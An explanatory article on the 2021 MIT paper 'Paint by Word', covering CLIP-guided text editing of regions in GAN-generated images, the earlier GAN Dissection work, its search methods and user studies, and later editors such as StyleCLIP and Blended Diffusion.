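# Antonio Torralba and "Paint by Word": editing generated images with text

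## The paper, its authors and the earlier work on GAN units

Paint by Word is a method for editing part of a computer-generated image by typing a description of the change. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that included the computer-vision researcher Antonio Torralba published it in March 2021. A user might start with a bedroom image made by a neural network, paint over the bed and type "A photo of a purple bed". The software then searches for new numbers inside the network that make the painted area look like a purple bed and leave the rest of the room unchanged.

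In *Paint by Word*, Andonian, Osmany and colleagues (2021) contrast their method with older tools that they compare to painting by number. Those tools offered a limited set of concepts, such as trees or doors, that their makers had chosen in advance. With free text, a user can ask for something "rustic" or "opulent", or for a happy dog, even if nobody foresaw the request when training the networks.

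The method also bears on whether any part of the network represented beds, or colour, before anyone typed a word. Some numbers inside the network change when the bed turns purple, but a convincing picture does not establish that such parts exist. Earlier work from the same laboratory looked for them directly, so it gives a standard for judging what Paint by Word can show.

### Generators, units and CLIP

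The images come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator guesses which images in a mixture of generated images and real photographs are real. Training repeatedly adjusts the discriminator to guess more accurately and the generator to make its guesses less accurate, until the generated images look much like the photographs. After training, a user needs only the generator.

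The generator, G, turns a latent vector z, which is a list of random numbers, into an image G(z). A different z gives a different bedroom. Some changes to z have a consistent effect. For example, adding the same list of numbers to many latent vectors may brighten all the resulting images, or zoom in on them. Researchers call such a change a direction.

The generator turns z into an image through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a feature map, a grid of numbers laid out like a coarse image. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue, whereas a feature map may have 512, each perhaps eight numbers high and eight wide. Each channel is called a unit. The grid keeps the layout of the picture, so the top left corner of a feature map mostly determines the top left corner of the image. This makes it possible to edit one region of the image by changing the numbers in the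 matching part of the feature map. Such edits are easier to describe if the generator is split in two at some layer. The early layers f turn z into an intermediate representation w, and the late layers h turn w into the image, so that G(z) = h(f(z)) = h(w).

Andonian and colleagues used two generators, neither of which accepts text. In their experiments, StyleGAN2, from Nvidia, generated one kind of subject at a time, either bedrooms or birds. BigGAN, from Google, covered a much broader range. One version was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects and animals, and another on Places, a collection of scenes.

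Paint by Word interprets text with CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images to score how well an image matches a text. It doesn't generate images, so a generator makes the image realistic, while CLIP measures how well it fits the words. Because the two networks were trained separately, anyone can swap in a better generator or a better scorer. Separate training also means that the generator has no fixed representation of a word like "rustic", and CLIP provides the link between word and image.

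### Versions and authors

*Paint by Word* has three versions on the preprint server arXiv, dated 19 March 2021, 24 March 2021 and 23 March 2023. In March 2021, the paper listed David Bau and Alex Andonian as equal contributors, followed by Audrey Cui, YeonHwan Park, Ali Jahanian, Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba, all at MIT. The 2023 version lists Andonian, Sabrina Osmany, Cui, Park, Jahanian, Torralba and Bau. It adds Osmany, from the Harvard Graduate School of Design, and omits Oliva. The method, equations and user-study figures are the same in the 2021 and 2023 texts.

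The 2023 version adds a statement of contributions. It credits Osmany with the concept and prototype for abstract words such as "minimal" and "rustic", including the data sets, experiments and analysis. It names Andonian, Cui, Jahanian and Bau as contributors to the method, and credits Park with implementing experiments and comparing results. It does not mention Torralba, so his specific role is not on record.

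Osmany's own method, described in *Visualizing Semiotics in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), uses an image classifier instead of a search with CLIP. Osmany trained the classifier on 6,400 web images for each of four adjectives (radiant, minimal, evil and dense), and then learned directions in BigGAN's latent space that raise or lower its score for an adjective. Moving z along the "evil" direction gave some cats longer ears and gleaming eyes, while "radiant" mostly changed colour and brightness across the whole image.

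Torralba's reasons for looking inside networks are easier to document than his share in this paper. He studied telecommunications engineering in Barcelona, took his doctorate in Grenoble and, according to his biography at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, *Antonio Torralba*, now heads MIT's faculty of artificial intelligence and decision-making. In March 2022 he accepted an honorary doctorate in Barcelona with a speech published in the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's *Acte d'investidura del Dr. Antonio Torralba com a doctor honoris causa* (2022). He said that neural networks had proved revolutionary but had also become opaque. The equations that describe them are fairly simple, but the representation they compute stayed hidden. His group therefore builds tools to describe that representation, using methods inspired by how neuroscientists study the brain, and he mentioned generative networks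 in particular. He later told the Catalan newspaper Ara, in *I have cameras too, and that doesn't make me a good photographer* (2025), that his research aims to understand what intelligence is, and that systems such as ChatGPT "can also be studied as natural objects".

The main tool of this kind is network dissection. Rough live notes of a talk by Torralba, *Antonio Torralba on machine vision, human vision* (Current Berkman People and Projects, 2017), describe how it began. The group had trained a network to recognise places, such as beaches, streets and hotel rooms. They found that some single units responded to lamps and others to cars or roads, although nobody had trained the network to find objects. The group could name more than half of the units.

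At first the naming depended on paid workers who looked at images. *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou, Torralba and colleagues, automated the naming. MIT News reported in June 2017 that the analysis had grown from one type of network with one task to four types with more than 20 tasks. Bau later wrote his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, with Torralba as his advisor.

### GAN Dissection

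Those networks all take images as input. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) applied the method to generators, which produce images. A generator of church scenes draws doors on buildings but rarely on trees. The researchers asked whether such a generator contains internal variables for doors and trees, or whether the objects emerge only as patterns of pixels.

Put loosely, the question has a trivial answer. The late layers h compute the whole image from w, so w must contain whatever it takes to draw the door. What Bau and colleagues wanted to know is how w contains it: whether the door depends mainly on a small set of units and hardly at all on the others. (Their paper uses the letters f and h the other way round.)

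They began by looking for matches between units and objects. For each generated image they took the feature map of one unit, enlarged it to the size of the image and kept only the area where its values exceed a threshold. A segmentation network, a separate program that assigns every pixel to a class such as table or wall, marked where the objects are. The score for a unit u and a class c is the intersection over union, the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

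$$
\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\left|\,(w_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\wedge s_c(x)\,\right|}{\mathbb{E}_z\left|\,(w_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\vee s_c(x)\,\right|},\qquad x=h(w)
$$

Here $w_u^{\uparrow}$ is the unit's enlarged feature map, $s_c(x)$ is the set of pixels in image x that belong to class c, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is an average over many latent vectors. The threshold $t_{u,c}$ is the value that makes the unit's active area most informative about the class. A score of 1 means that the active area and the class's pixels coincide in every image, and 0 means that they never overlap.

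The generators were Progressive GANs, a forerunner of StyleGAN2, each trained on one type of scene. In a dining-room generator, one unit in the third layer matched tables with a score of 0.34 over 1,000 images. Two patches of equal size score about that much when half of each lies inside the other, so the match is clear but loose. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit is unlikely to be tracking only a texture. In all, 31 of the 512 units in that layer matched tables or parts of tables. In the fourth layer of a living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas.

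What the units match also varies by layer. In the living-room generator, almost no units in the first layer matched an object, while many in layers 4 to 7 did. From layer 10 onwards, the units matched materials, edges and colours. The choice of where to split a generator into f and h therefore determines what kind of thing the units at the split represent.

A match is only a correlation, however. A unit might light up wherever there is a table without doing anything to produce the table. So Bau and colleagues intervened. To ablate a set of units U, they set its values in w to zero at chosen positions P. To insert it, they set the values to a constant, the average that those units take where the object is present. The late layers then computed the image as usual, and the segmentation network measured how much of the object had gone or come. The difference is the average causal effect of the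 set:

$$
\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}_{z,P}\left[s_c(x_{\text{inserted}})\right]-\mathbb{E}_{z,P}\left[s_c(x_{\text{ablated}})\right]
$$

Objects tend to depend on several units together, and 512 units have far too many subsets to test one by one. For each object, the researchers instead gave every unit a number between 0 and 1 that set the strength of the intervention. They adjusted these numbers by gradient descent, with a penalty that kept most of them low. The 20 units with the highest numbers formed the set for that object.

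In a generator of conference rooms, switching off the 20 units for people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects from the images. Switching off the units for tables and chairs only made them smaller or sparser. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are hard to remove when they are a standard part of the scene in the training images, like chairs in a conference room or a window in a bedroom. Another possible explanation is that more than 20 units contribute to the objects that matter most in a scene.

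The clearest result came from units that were active wherever the images had ugly blotches and distortions. A person could find 20 such units among 512 in about ten minutes by looking at the ten images that activated each unit most. When Bau and colleagues switched these units off, the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real photographs, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were switched off. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% when random units were switched off. The distances were measured on images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the gain for an ordinary sample is probably smaller. Even so, it is hard to see how the repair could work unless those units were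 a cause of the damage.

Inserting objects gave more complicated results. The researchers set 20 door units in the fourth layer of a church generator to their usual door value at a single position. On a building, this produced a door, especially where there was already a window or brickwork. The same intervention on five buildings produced five different doors, each suited to its wall in size, style and orientation. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The team traced the change through the later layers and found that it grew until layer 12, and that its effect on the last feature map was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not explain how the late layers suppress a door in the sky.

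The door units therefore cause doors only in combination with their surroundings and the computation that follows in h. This is firm evidence about the inside of the network, because the experimenters changed a known part and held everything else at that layer fixed. However, they measured the effect in the finished image with a segmentation network, which makes mistakes. For example, it reported sky, ground and buildings in distorted bedrooms from an older GAN.

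In 2019 the laboratory turned these unit edits into GANPaint, a tool for editing real photographs. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The tool found a representation that roughly reproduced the photograph, switched units on or off where the user painted, and then spent about 30 seconds adjusting the generator's late layers so that the unpainted part matched the original. Removing chairs could leave fragments that looked like chair legs, and the tool could not add objects that the generator had never learned to make.

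Torralba had the missing doors in mind when he discussed this tool in July 2019, in MIT News' *Teaching artificial intelligence to create visuals with more common sense*. He said that a user may ask for an object in an impossible place and get nothing, and that the tool "opens a window" for researchers onto how a GAN learns to represent the world.

*GAN Dissection* names units using a segmentation network that recognises 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials, so a unit that responds to anything else gets no name or a wrong one. Bau and colleagues compared these names with human descriptions for the 512 units in the fourth layer of a living-room generator. For each unit, between five and nine people described the image patches that activated it most in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the answers agreed on the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace"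 or "wicker". The automatic method gave 154 of those 201 units a confident label, meaning one that scored above the fairly low threshold of 0.05. In 104 cases the label was the same word people had used, and most of the others differed only in how specific they were, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". Other raters accepted 149 of the 154 automatic labels.

The labels are good when the list has a word for what a unit responds to. People could name 47 units that the method could not. One of these responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures, for which the segmentation network has no class. People did not agree on a name for the remaining 311 units, even though they could use any words they liked.

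A brush made from units can paint only concepts that someone has already identified and labeled. Osmany's classifier is similarly limited, because each new adjective requires thousands of new example images and more training. To paint a bed "rustic" with the tools of *GAN Dissection*, someone would first have to train a segmentation network to recognize rustic pixels, and even then the generator might not have matching units.

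## How Paint by Word edits one region to match a description

Paint by Word searches for numbers that make the generator produce an image CLIP scores as a good match for the description. It doesn't look for the part of the generator that corresponds to a word, so it needs no list of labelled units. In its simplest form, the search makes a whole image from a description. The rest of the method deals with problems that arise when a user wants to change one object and keep everything else.

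### Searching for a whole image

CLIP converts an image into one list of numbers and a text into another. Its score C(x, t) for an image x and a text t measures how closely the two lists point the same way. To make an image from a text, Andonian and colleagues look for the latent vector whose image scores highest:

$$z^{*}=\arg\max_{z}\,C(G(z),t)$$

Neither network changes during the search. The software starts with some z, generates an image, scores it, alters z and tries again.

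Artists were already doing this. OpenAI released CLIP on 5 January 2021. A couple of weeks later, according to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a history of the early CLIP art scene, @advadnoun on Twitter published the code for Big Sleep, which used CLIP to search the latent space of BigGAN. @advadnoun is the artist and researcher Ryan Murdock, according to his residency profile, Stochastic Labs' *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*. Andonian and colleagues credit Murdock with observing that CLIP can supply gradients to guide a generator. A gradient gives, for each number in z, how much the score would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. A program can use it to choose the next z.

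Big Sleep's pictures were more dreamlike than realistic. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) gave it the text "A photo of a blue dog" and did not get a clearly recognisable one. Big Sleep also generates an entire picture, but a Paint by Word user already has one and wants to keep most of it.

### Confining the change to the painted region

An obvious first step is to hide everything except the painted area from CLIP. The mask m is a grid with a 1 at every painted pixel and a 0 everywhere else. The masked score is

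$$C_{t,m}(x)=C(x\odot m,\,t)$$

where ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. If the user has painted over a bed, CLIP scores a cut-out of the bed with the rest of the room blanked out.

Andonian and colleagues tried this on a StyleGAN2 bedroom with the text "A photo of a purple bed". The rest of the room changed along with the bed, even though the mask excluded it from the score. StyleGAN2's early layers turn z into a single style vector, and every later layer uses this vector to adjust the channels of the feature map in the same way at all positions. A new style that turns the bed purple therefore affects the walls and floor too.

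Penalizing changes to the walls would not be enough either. If every z that makes the bed purple also alters the room, the search can only find a compromise between a purple bed and an unchanged room.

The solution was to change what the search may vary. Andonian and colleagues start from the intermediate representation w = f(z) of the original image. They keep the part outside the mask, w₀ = w − w⊙m, exactly as it was, and leave the part inside free:

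$$G_{z,m}(w)=h(w_0+w\odot m)$$

This design, called the split generator, needs no new training because h is the same set of late layers as before and only its input differs. The search now runs over w instead of z.

In BigGAN, w is the feature map produced by the first convolutional block. The software shrinks the mask to the size of that feature map, keeps the original values outside the mask, and lets the values in every channel vary inside it.

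StyleGAN2 needs a different arrangement because a style vector has no spatial layout, so a mask can't select part of it. The generator can be pictured as using a separate copy of the vector at each position in the image. In an ordinary image, all the copies are identical. In the split generator, positions outside the mask keep the original style and positions inside share a new one. This happens at every layer, with the mask resized to fit each layer's grid. The search could then turn the bed purple without altering the rest of the bedroom.

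A change inside the mask can still spread slightly past its edge. The late layers are convolutional, so each number in a feature map depends on several neighbouring numbers in the previous map. Some of this mixing is probably useful, since a bed should share the light of its room, but too much would spoil the surroundings, so the method limits it with a penalty.

### The loss

The search minimises a loss with two terms:

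$$\mathcal{L}(w)=-C_{t,m}\big(G_{z,m}(w)\big)+\lambda\,d\big(x\odot(1-m),\;G_{z,m}(w)\odot(1-m)\big)$$

The first term is the negative of CLIP's masked score, so a better match gives a lower loss. The second term compares the original image x with the edited one outside the mask. The distance d is the sum of a pixel-by-pixel difference and LPIPS, which approximates how similar two images look to people. The weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes changes outside the mask.

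Suppose that the search has produced two purple beds. Edit A is a dull purple and leaves the room almost untouched. Edit B is a richer purple, but the colour has crept into the carpet. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score inside the mask | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Pixel difference outside | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| LPIPS outside | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| Distance d | 0.02 | 0.10 |
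| Loss with λ = 0.5 | −0.300 | −0.290 |
| Loss with λ = 0.1 | −0.308 | −0.330 |

Edit A has the lower loss when λ is 0.5, but reducing λ to 0.1 shrinks the penalty for the stain on the carpet enough that edit B has the lower loss instead.

Inside the mask only CLIP's score counts, so the search may replace the bed with one of another shape if that raises the score. Neither term measures whether the new bed suits the room, because CLIP receives only the cut-out and the penalty covers only the surroundings. Any match between the bed and the room has to come from the late layers, which compute the whole image at once.

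### Adam, CMA-ES and the yellow bird

The loss defines which edit is best, and the usual tool for finding it is Adam, a standard optimizer that follows the gradient. Andonian and colleagues tested Adam on the whole-image task, using the text "A photo of a yellow bird flying through the air" and a StyleGAN2 trained on photographs of birds. The score improved quickly and steadily, but the longer Adam ran, the less the picture looked like a flying bird. After several minutes, the picture had a very good score, but it also had obvious artificial blotches and did not resemble a photograph of a bird at all.

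This is an adversarial image. Andonian and colleagues attribute it to training, which makes each network do well on average over many images but can leave it doing very badly on individual ones. A search that can pick any single z can find one where the generator makes an unnatural picture and CLIP still gives it a high score.

Liu and colleagues independently ran into the same problem with BigGAN. They started from a picture of a dog and used Adam to maximise CLIP's score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours. They then maximised the average score over many copies of the image, each randomly recoloured, shifted, resized or partly cut out, and the dog soon became a white cat. The plain CLIP score had risen about as much in both attempts. Only the averaged score distinguished the real success from the spurious one, because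 an accidental pattern that raises the score of one exact image rarely does so across all the altered copies.

Andonian and colleagues kept the plain score and changed the search. They used CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Where Adam moves a single point, CMA-ES moves a cloud of points, described by a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a centre, a shape and an overall size. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the procedure, which repeats the following steps:

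1. Draw a number of candidates at random from the cloud. In the bird test, each candidate is a latent vector.
2. Generate an image from each candidate, compute its loss and rank the candidates from best to worst.
3. Move the centre of the cloud to a weighted average of the better candidates, typically the top half, with the best counting most.
4. Stretch the cloud along the lines that led from the old centre to the good candidates, so that the next round explores more in those directions.
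5. Adjust the overall size. If the centre has been moving the same way for several rounds, enlarge the cloud so that it gets there faster. If recent moves have cancelled each other out, shrink it.

In the fourth stage, Hansen measures the good steps from the old centre because measuring their spread around the new one would narrow the cloud in the direction of progress, and the search could stall before it found a good solution.

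CMA-ES uses no gradient, only the ranking of the candidates, so an extremely high score counts for no more than any other first place. This gives it some protection against adversarial images. A latent vector that fools CLIP may sit on a narrow peak, surrounded by vectors with ordinary scores. Adam can climb such a peak by following the gradient. Random draws will mostly miss it, and if one does land there, its neighbours will score poorly in the next round and the centre of the search will drift away. CMA-ES favours broad regions where most samples score fairly well, which are more likely to contain real yellow birds. In the test, its images never scored as well as Adam's but looked far more like birds.

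CMA-ES may have produced better pictures only because it stopped at a lower score. Andonian and colleagues ran both methods for the same length of time, and CMA-ES had not raised the score as far by the end. Adam's bird got worse as the score rose, so any search that stopped at a lower score might have given a better picture. Comparing the methods at equal scores would help to settle this. Stopping early doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, though, because when Adam was used to turn a dog into a cat, it never produced a cat on its way to the high score.

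As the cloud shrinks, CMA-ES becomes more like a search for a single point, and Hansen warns that it can still end in a local optimum. For the images that human raters later compared, Andonian and colleagues ran CMA-ES first and then Adam, and the raters preferred the results to those of Adam alone. Gradients seem to do less harm once a wider search has found a good place to start.

CMA-ES is also slow because every round requires many images. Liu and colleagues found that Adam was 20 times faster than BasinCMA, a related method. They kept Adam, but first scored 10,000 random starting points and built the search from at most 15 of the best.

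Later work generated images with CLIP without using CMA-ES or a GAN. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), Fort and Whitaker use CLIP's gradient to optimize an image directly, building it as a sum of layers from very coarse to very fine. This suppresses the fine-grained patterns that fool the network. They also use several CLIP models and many altered copies of the image at once. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopts the technique because an unrestricted search over pixels can produce adversarial patterns instead of real content. The gradient alone therefore didn't cause the problem with the yellow bird. The search also lacked a restriction that ruled out accidental patterns, which CMA-ES happened to provide.

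### What an edit can show about the network

Paint by Word and *GAN Dissection* both make changes in the middle of a generator, and the later layers then produce the image. *GAN Dissection* changes only a few chosen units at chosen positions, such as the 20 units for doors. Paint by Word chooses only the positions and uses a search to find the new values. The search can change every unit at those positions in BigGAN, or the style that adjusts every unit there in StyleGAN2.

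Because Paint by Word can change all the numbers in the region, a successful edit reveals much less about which units matter. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues mention that setting all the units at a position to their typical values for an object tends to produce that object. They treated this as the starting point for finding the few units responsible, not as a discovery. A purple bed from Paint by Word likewise shows that some combination of all the numbers in the region produces a purple bed, but not whether ten units matter or five hundred.

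CLIP cannot narrow down the choice of w, because it receives only pixels. Two different settings of w that produced the same picture would get the same score, so nothing in the search would favor the one the generator normally uses. The search also starts again for each image. The values that turned one bed purple may do nothing useful to another, whereas the door units worked on many churches.

A further difficulty, which Andonian and colleagues point out, is that the split generator can produce images that the original generator could not. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had already worked out the consequences of searching only the late layers in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*. Given the right w, h can make every image that the full generator can, but it may also make others, from a w that f never produces. So if h cannot make an image, the full generator cannot either. They used this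 to find gaps in what a generator had learned. They searched for the w that best reproduced each of a set of real photographs, and saw that large human figures vanished from the reconstructions of churches.

Bau and colleagues also limited their search by allowing only small changes to the output of each early layer and penalising them. The loss in Paint by Word has no such term. It penalises changes to the picture outside the mask, but inside the mask w can move any distance from its usual values if that improves the score.

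A successful edit is therefore evidence of what the late layers can render, but not that the network already represented the word. For example, the ImageNet training photographs contain no blue fire trucks, yet when Andonian and colleagues asked BigGAN for one, they got a vehicle with some blue parts and considerable distortion. The late layers could put blue on a truck, but it would be odd to conclude from this that BigGAN already represented blue fire trucks. The purple bed is a less extreme case, because the unsplit search suggests that the full StyleGAN2 can also make purple beds if the rest of the room is allowed to change. Even so, neither search identifies anything inside the network that represents "purple".

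Researchers who study language models have since examined the same weakness in their own interventions. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily combining two normal states can produce an abnormal one. Suppose all the normal states of a network lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, including one at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the origin and therefore outside the circle. The split generator also combines parts of two states, using the old w outside the mask and a new one inside. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if the later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it triggers computations that the network does not otherwise perform. In the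 second case, the output can look exactly right and still mislead researchers about how the network normally works.

How often this happens is less clear. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test sentences, such as "The king from Paris said that", which the model continues with "he" or "she". They then searched for an internal change that would flip the pronoun. When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful changes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful changes relied on such abnormal activity. The figure was about 30% for another unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a grammar task, but only when the search could not use the model's normal route. The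 test is also unreliable for pathways that keep every unit within its usual range.

These results come from language models, and the rates may differ in an image generator. They do suggest that a successful optimized edit may have used either a normal or an abnormal route. To test the purple bed edit, a researcher could apply the same change in w to other bedrooms and see whether their beds also turn purple. If they do, the change is a direction in the generator's own representation, and the researcher could then look for the units responsible for it.

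## What the user studies measured and how later editors compare

A search can raise an image's CLIP score while making the picture worse, so the score can't be used to determine whether an edit worked. Andonian and colleagues therefore asked people to compare pictures, in one study of whole images of birds and a larger one of edits to beds.

### Birds from written descriptions

The bird study tested only the search for a whole image, without a mask or split generator. Andonian and colleagues trained a StyleGAN2 on bird photographs without captions or species names. They took 500 written descriptions of birds from a data set that OpenAI had also used to evaluate DALL-E, its 2021 image generator. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw two images at a time and answered separate questions about which looked more realistic and which fitted the description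 better. Three workers judged each pair.

| CMA-ES followed by Adam, against | Better match to the text | More realistic |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 65.4% | 89% |
| Adam alone | 66.2% | 75.2% |

Random choices would give 50%. If each description produced one pair, chance would rarely shift a figure by more than five points, so all four results are clear wins.

The comparison with Adam is a better test of the method, because both versions used the same generator and CLIP model and differed only in the search. The paper gives no run times for this study, so part of the gain could still come from a longer search.

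Andonian and colleagues write that beating DALL-E does not make their system superior, because their generator, trained only on birds, "utterly fails to draw any other type of subject". That training should help it make realistic birds, which may be why its lead is much wider on realism than on matching the text. DALL-E also had the benefit of CLIP, which was used to pick the best of its finished images. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a generator trained without text can follow descriptions well, at least for one kind of subject.

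### Ten edits to each of 300 bedrooms

For the second study, Andonian and colleagues generated 300 images of bedrooms with StyleGAN2 and painted a mask by hand over one bed in each. They edited every bed ten times, using words from a list of 50 that covered colours, textures, states, styles and shapes. Two people compared each of the 3,000 edited images with its original, without knowing which was which. They chose the image that fitted the word better and, separately, the one that looked more realistic.

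| | Colour | Texture | State | Style | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters: edit matches better | 72.8% | 46.5% | 40.6% | 37.2% | 31.7% |
| Both raters: original matches better | 3.9% | 13.2% | 20.0% | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| All votes for the edit on match | 84% | 67% | 60% | 58% | 54% |
| Both raters: edit more realistic | 13.1% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 26.1% | 25.4% |
| Both raters: original more realistic | 48.8% | 34.1% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
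| All votes for the edit on realism | 32% | 42% | 46% | 49% | 49% |

The two rows for all votes are not in the paper but were calculated from its figures by adding half of the split decisions to the unanimous ones.

Two raters guessing at random would both choose the edit 25% of the time, both choose the original 25% of the time, and disagree half the time. The colour results are far from that pattern. Colour was the easiest test, since few of the original beds were likely to be orange and even a rough orange tint would fit the word better. Orange did best of all 50 words, and "Scandinavian" did worst.

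For shape edits, the raters' choices were close to guessing. A rater picked the reshaped bed over the untouched one only 54% of the time. The raters agreed on the reshaped bed for 31.7% of the edits and on the untouched one for 22.8%, and they disagreed about the other 45.5%. If the five categories were about equal in size, each held some 600 edits, and the gap between 31.7% and 22.8% would be too large to be pure luck. The split generator's design may partly explain the small effect. It applies a single new style to the masked area, which suits a colour or a fabric better than a new outline, and the new bed has to fit the area painted over the old one. Andonian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

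The edits that best matched their text descriptions looked least realistic. Some had visible faults, such as blurred colours, while others had no obvious fault except that the bed no longer suited its surroundings. Andonian and colleagues mention a gold bed in a cream-coloured room and an ugly bed in a hotel room, and count such edits among the most interesting in the study. The raters were probably judging how typical the room looked as well as how well the software had drawn it, but a user who asks for an ugly bed in a hotel room wants something unusual.

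The better realism figures for style and shape edits don't indicate much success either. Raters chose the edited image about half the time, as one would expect if many of these edits barely changed the bed and so left it looking just as realistic.

### What the studies left out

For local edits, raters compared Paint by Word's beds only with the unedited image, not with beds from another editing tool or from the ordinary, unsplit generator. The case for the split generator therefore rests on a single illustrated example, the purple bed. The raters also did not separately judge whether the rest of the room had stayed the same, although the split was meant to keep it the same.

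The evidence for BigGAN is a handful of chosen pictures, including a camping tent, a "magnificent dome", a bouquet of flowers and a dog made to look happy or sad. It was candid to include the failed blue fire truck, but chosen examples don't show how often the edits succeed.

Every edited picture came from a generator. To edit a photograph, a user would first have to find numbers that make the generator reproduce it, a problem known as GAN inversion. Andonian and colleagues assume that this problem is already solved.

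Other researchers could not easily fill these gaps. The 2021 paper promised code and data "upon publication", and the 2023 version repeated the promise. Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried (2021) wanted to compare their own editor with Paint by Word in *Blended Diffusion for Text-driven Editing of Natural Images*, but neither the code nor the models were available, so they had to extract the pictures and masks from the paper.

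### StyleCLIP and reusable directions

*StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, also 2021) combines StyleGAN2 with CLIP in three editing methods. None of them uses a mask, so an edit can affect the whole image.

The simplest method is similar to Paint by Word, but it uses gradient descent and penalises distance from the original latent vector, which keeps the search near values that the generator normally uses. For faces, it adds a penalty if a face-recognition network no longer matches the face to the same person. One edit took 98 seconds.

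The second method trains a small network for one text, such as "curly hair". Training takes 10 to 12 hours, after which the network edits any face in 75 milliseconds. It can produce a different change for each face, but Patashnik and colleagues found that the changes were much alike. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average ranged from 0.73 for purple hair to 0.84 for curly hair. Using one network for all the changes for a given text may make them more similar. Still, the result suggested that a single direction might work for every face.

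The third method computes such a direction from words. It starts with two descriptions, such as "a sports car" and "a car". CLIP turns each into a list of numbers, averaged over many phrasings, and the difference between the lists, Δt, represents what makes a car sporty. The software then takes the numbers that StyleGAN2 uses to adjust its channels and varies them one at a time. For each number c, it generates 100 pairs of images that differ only in c and records how CLIP's list for the image moves, Δi<sub>c</sub>. The relevance of c is the average extent to which this movement follows Δt:

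$$r_c=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta i_c\cdot\Delta t\right],\qquad \Delta s_c=\begin{cases} r_c & \text{if } |r_c|\ge\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold β removes numbers that have little to do with the text. Each edit multiplies the resulting direction Δs by a chosen strength and adds it to the style of any image. For "grey hair", a high threshold changed only the hair's colour, while a lower one also added wrinkles and changed the face shape. The preparation takes four hours, after which each edit takes 72 milliseconds.

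This procedure is more like *GAN Dissection* than Paint by Word. It changes one known part of the generator at a time and measures the effect on the image, using CLIP instead of the segmentation network. The resulting direction identifies particular numbers inside the generator and works on many images, whereas nobody reported testing the purple bed edit on other images. It is still not certain what the direction represents, because if an edit for grey hair also adds wrinkles, the link may come from the generator or from what CLIP learned to associate with the words.

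StyleCLIP can edit real photographs once a separate network has encoded them, but only if they show the kind of subject the generator produces. Even within that limit, Patashnik and colleagues turned tigers into lions easily but had less success turning them into wolves. A direction for "Trump" produced general features, such as blond hair, but not his face. The second method, which adapts the change to each image, did better with the same text.

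### Blended Diffusion and PaintByWord++

Avrahami and colleagues wanted to edit any photograph, so they replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It can produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

They first tried to protect the background with a penalty like the one in Paint by Word's loss. At a penalty weight of 100, the request "a dog" changed the entire photograph, and at 10,000 no dog appeared. A weight of 1,000 only roughly preserved the background and still severely limited the dog.

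Their solution, like the split generator, holds one part fixed and leaves the other free. The software adds noise to the photograph and then removes it in steps. At each step it does the following:

1. Remove some noise from the whole picture, using CLIP's gradient to push the masked area towards the text. Call the result x<sub>fg</sub>.
2. Take the original photograph and add the amount of noise that belongs to this step. Call this x<sub>bg</sub>.
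3. Combine the two, using the edited picture inside the mask and the original outside it:

$$x_{t-1}=x_{\text{fg}}\odot m+x_{\text{bg}}\odot(1-m)$$

The combined picture may have a visible seam, but the next round of noise removal processes it as one image and tends to smooth the seam away. At the end, the software copies the original pixels back outside the mask, so the background is identical to the original, which the split generator could not guarantee.

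Avrahami and colleagues also encountered adversarial images. They kept using the gradient but averaged it over 16 randomly distorted copies of the picture, much as Liu and colleagues had done with BigGAN.

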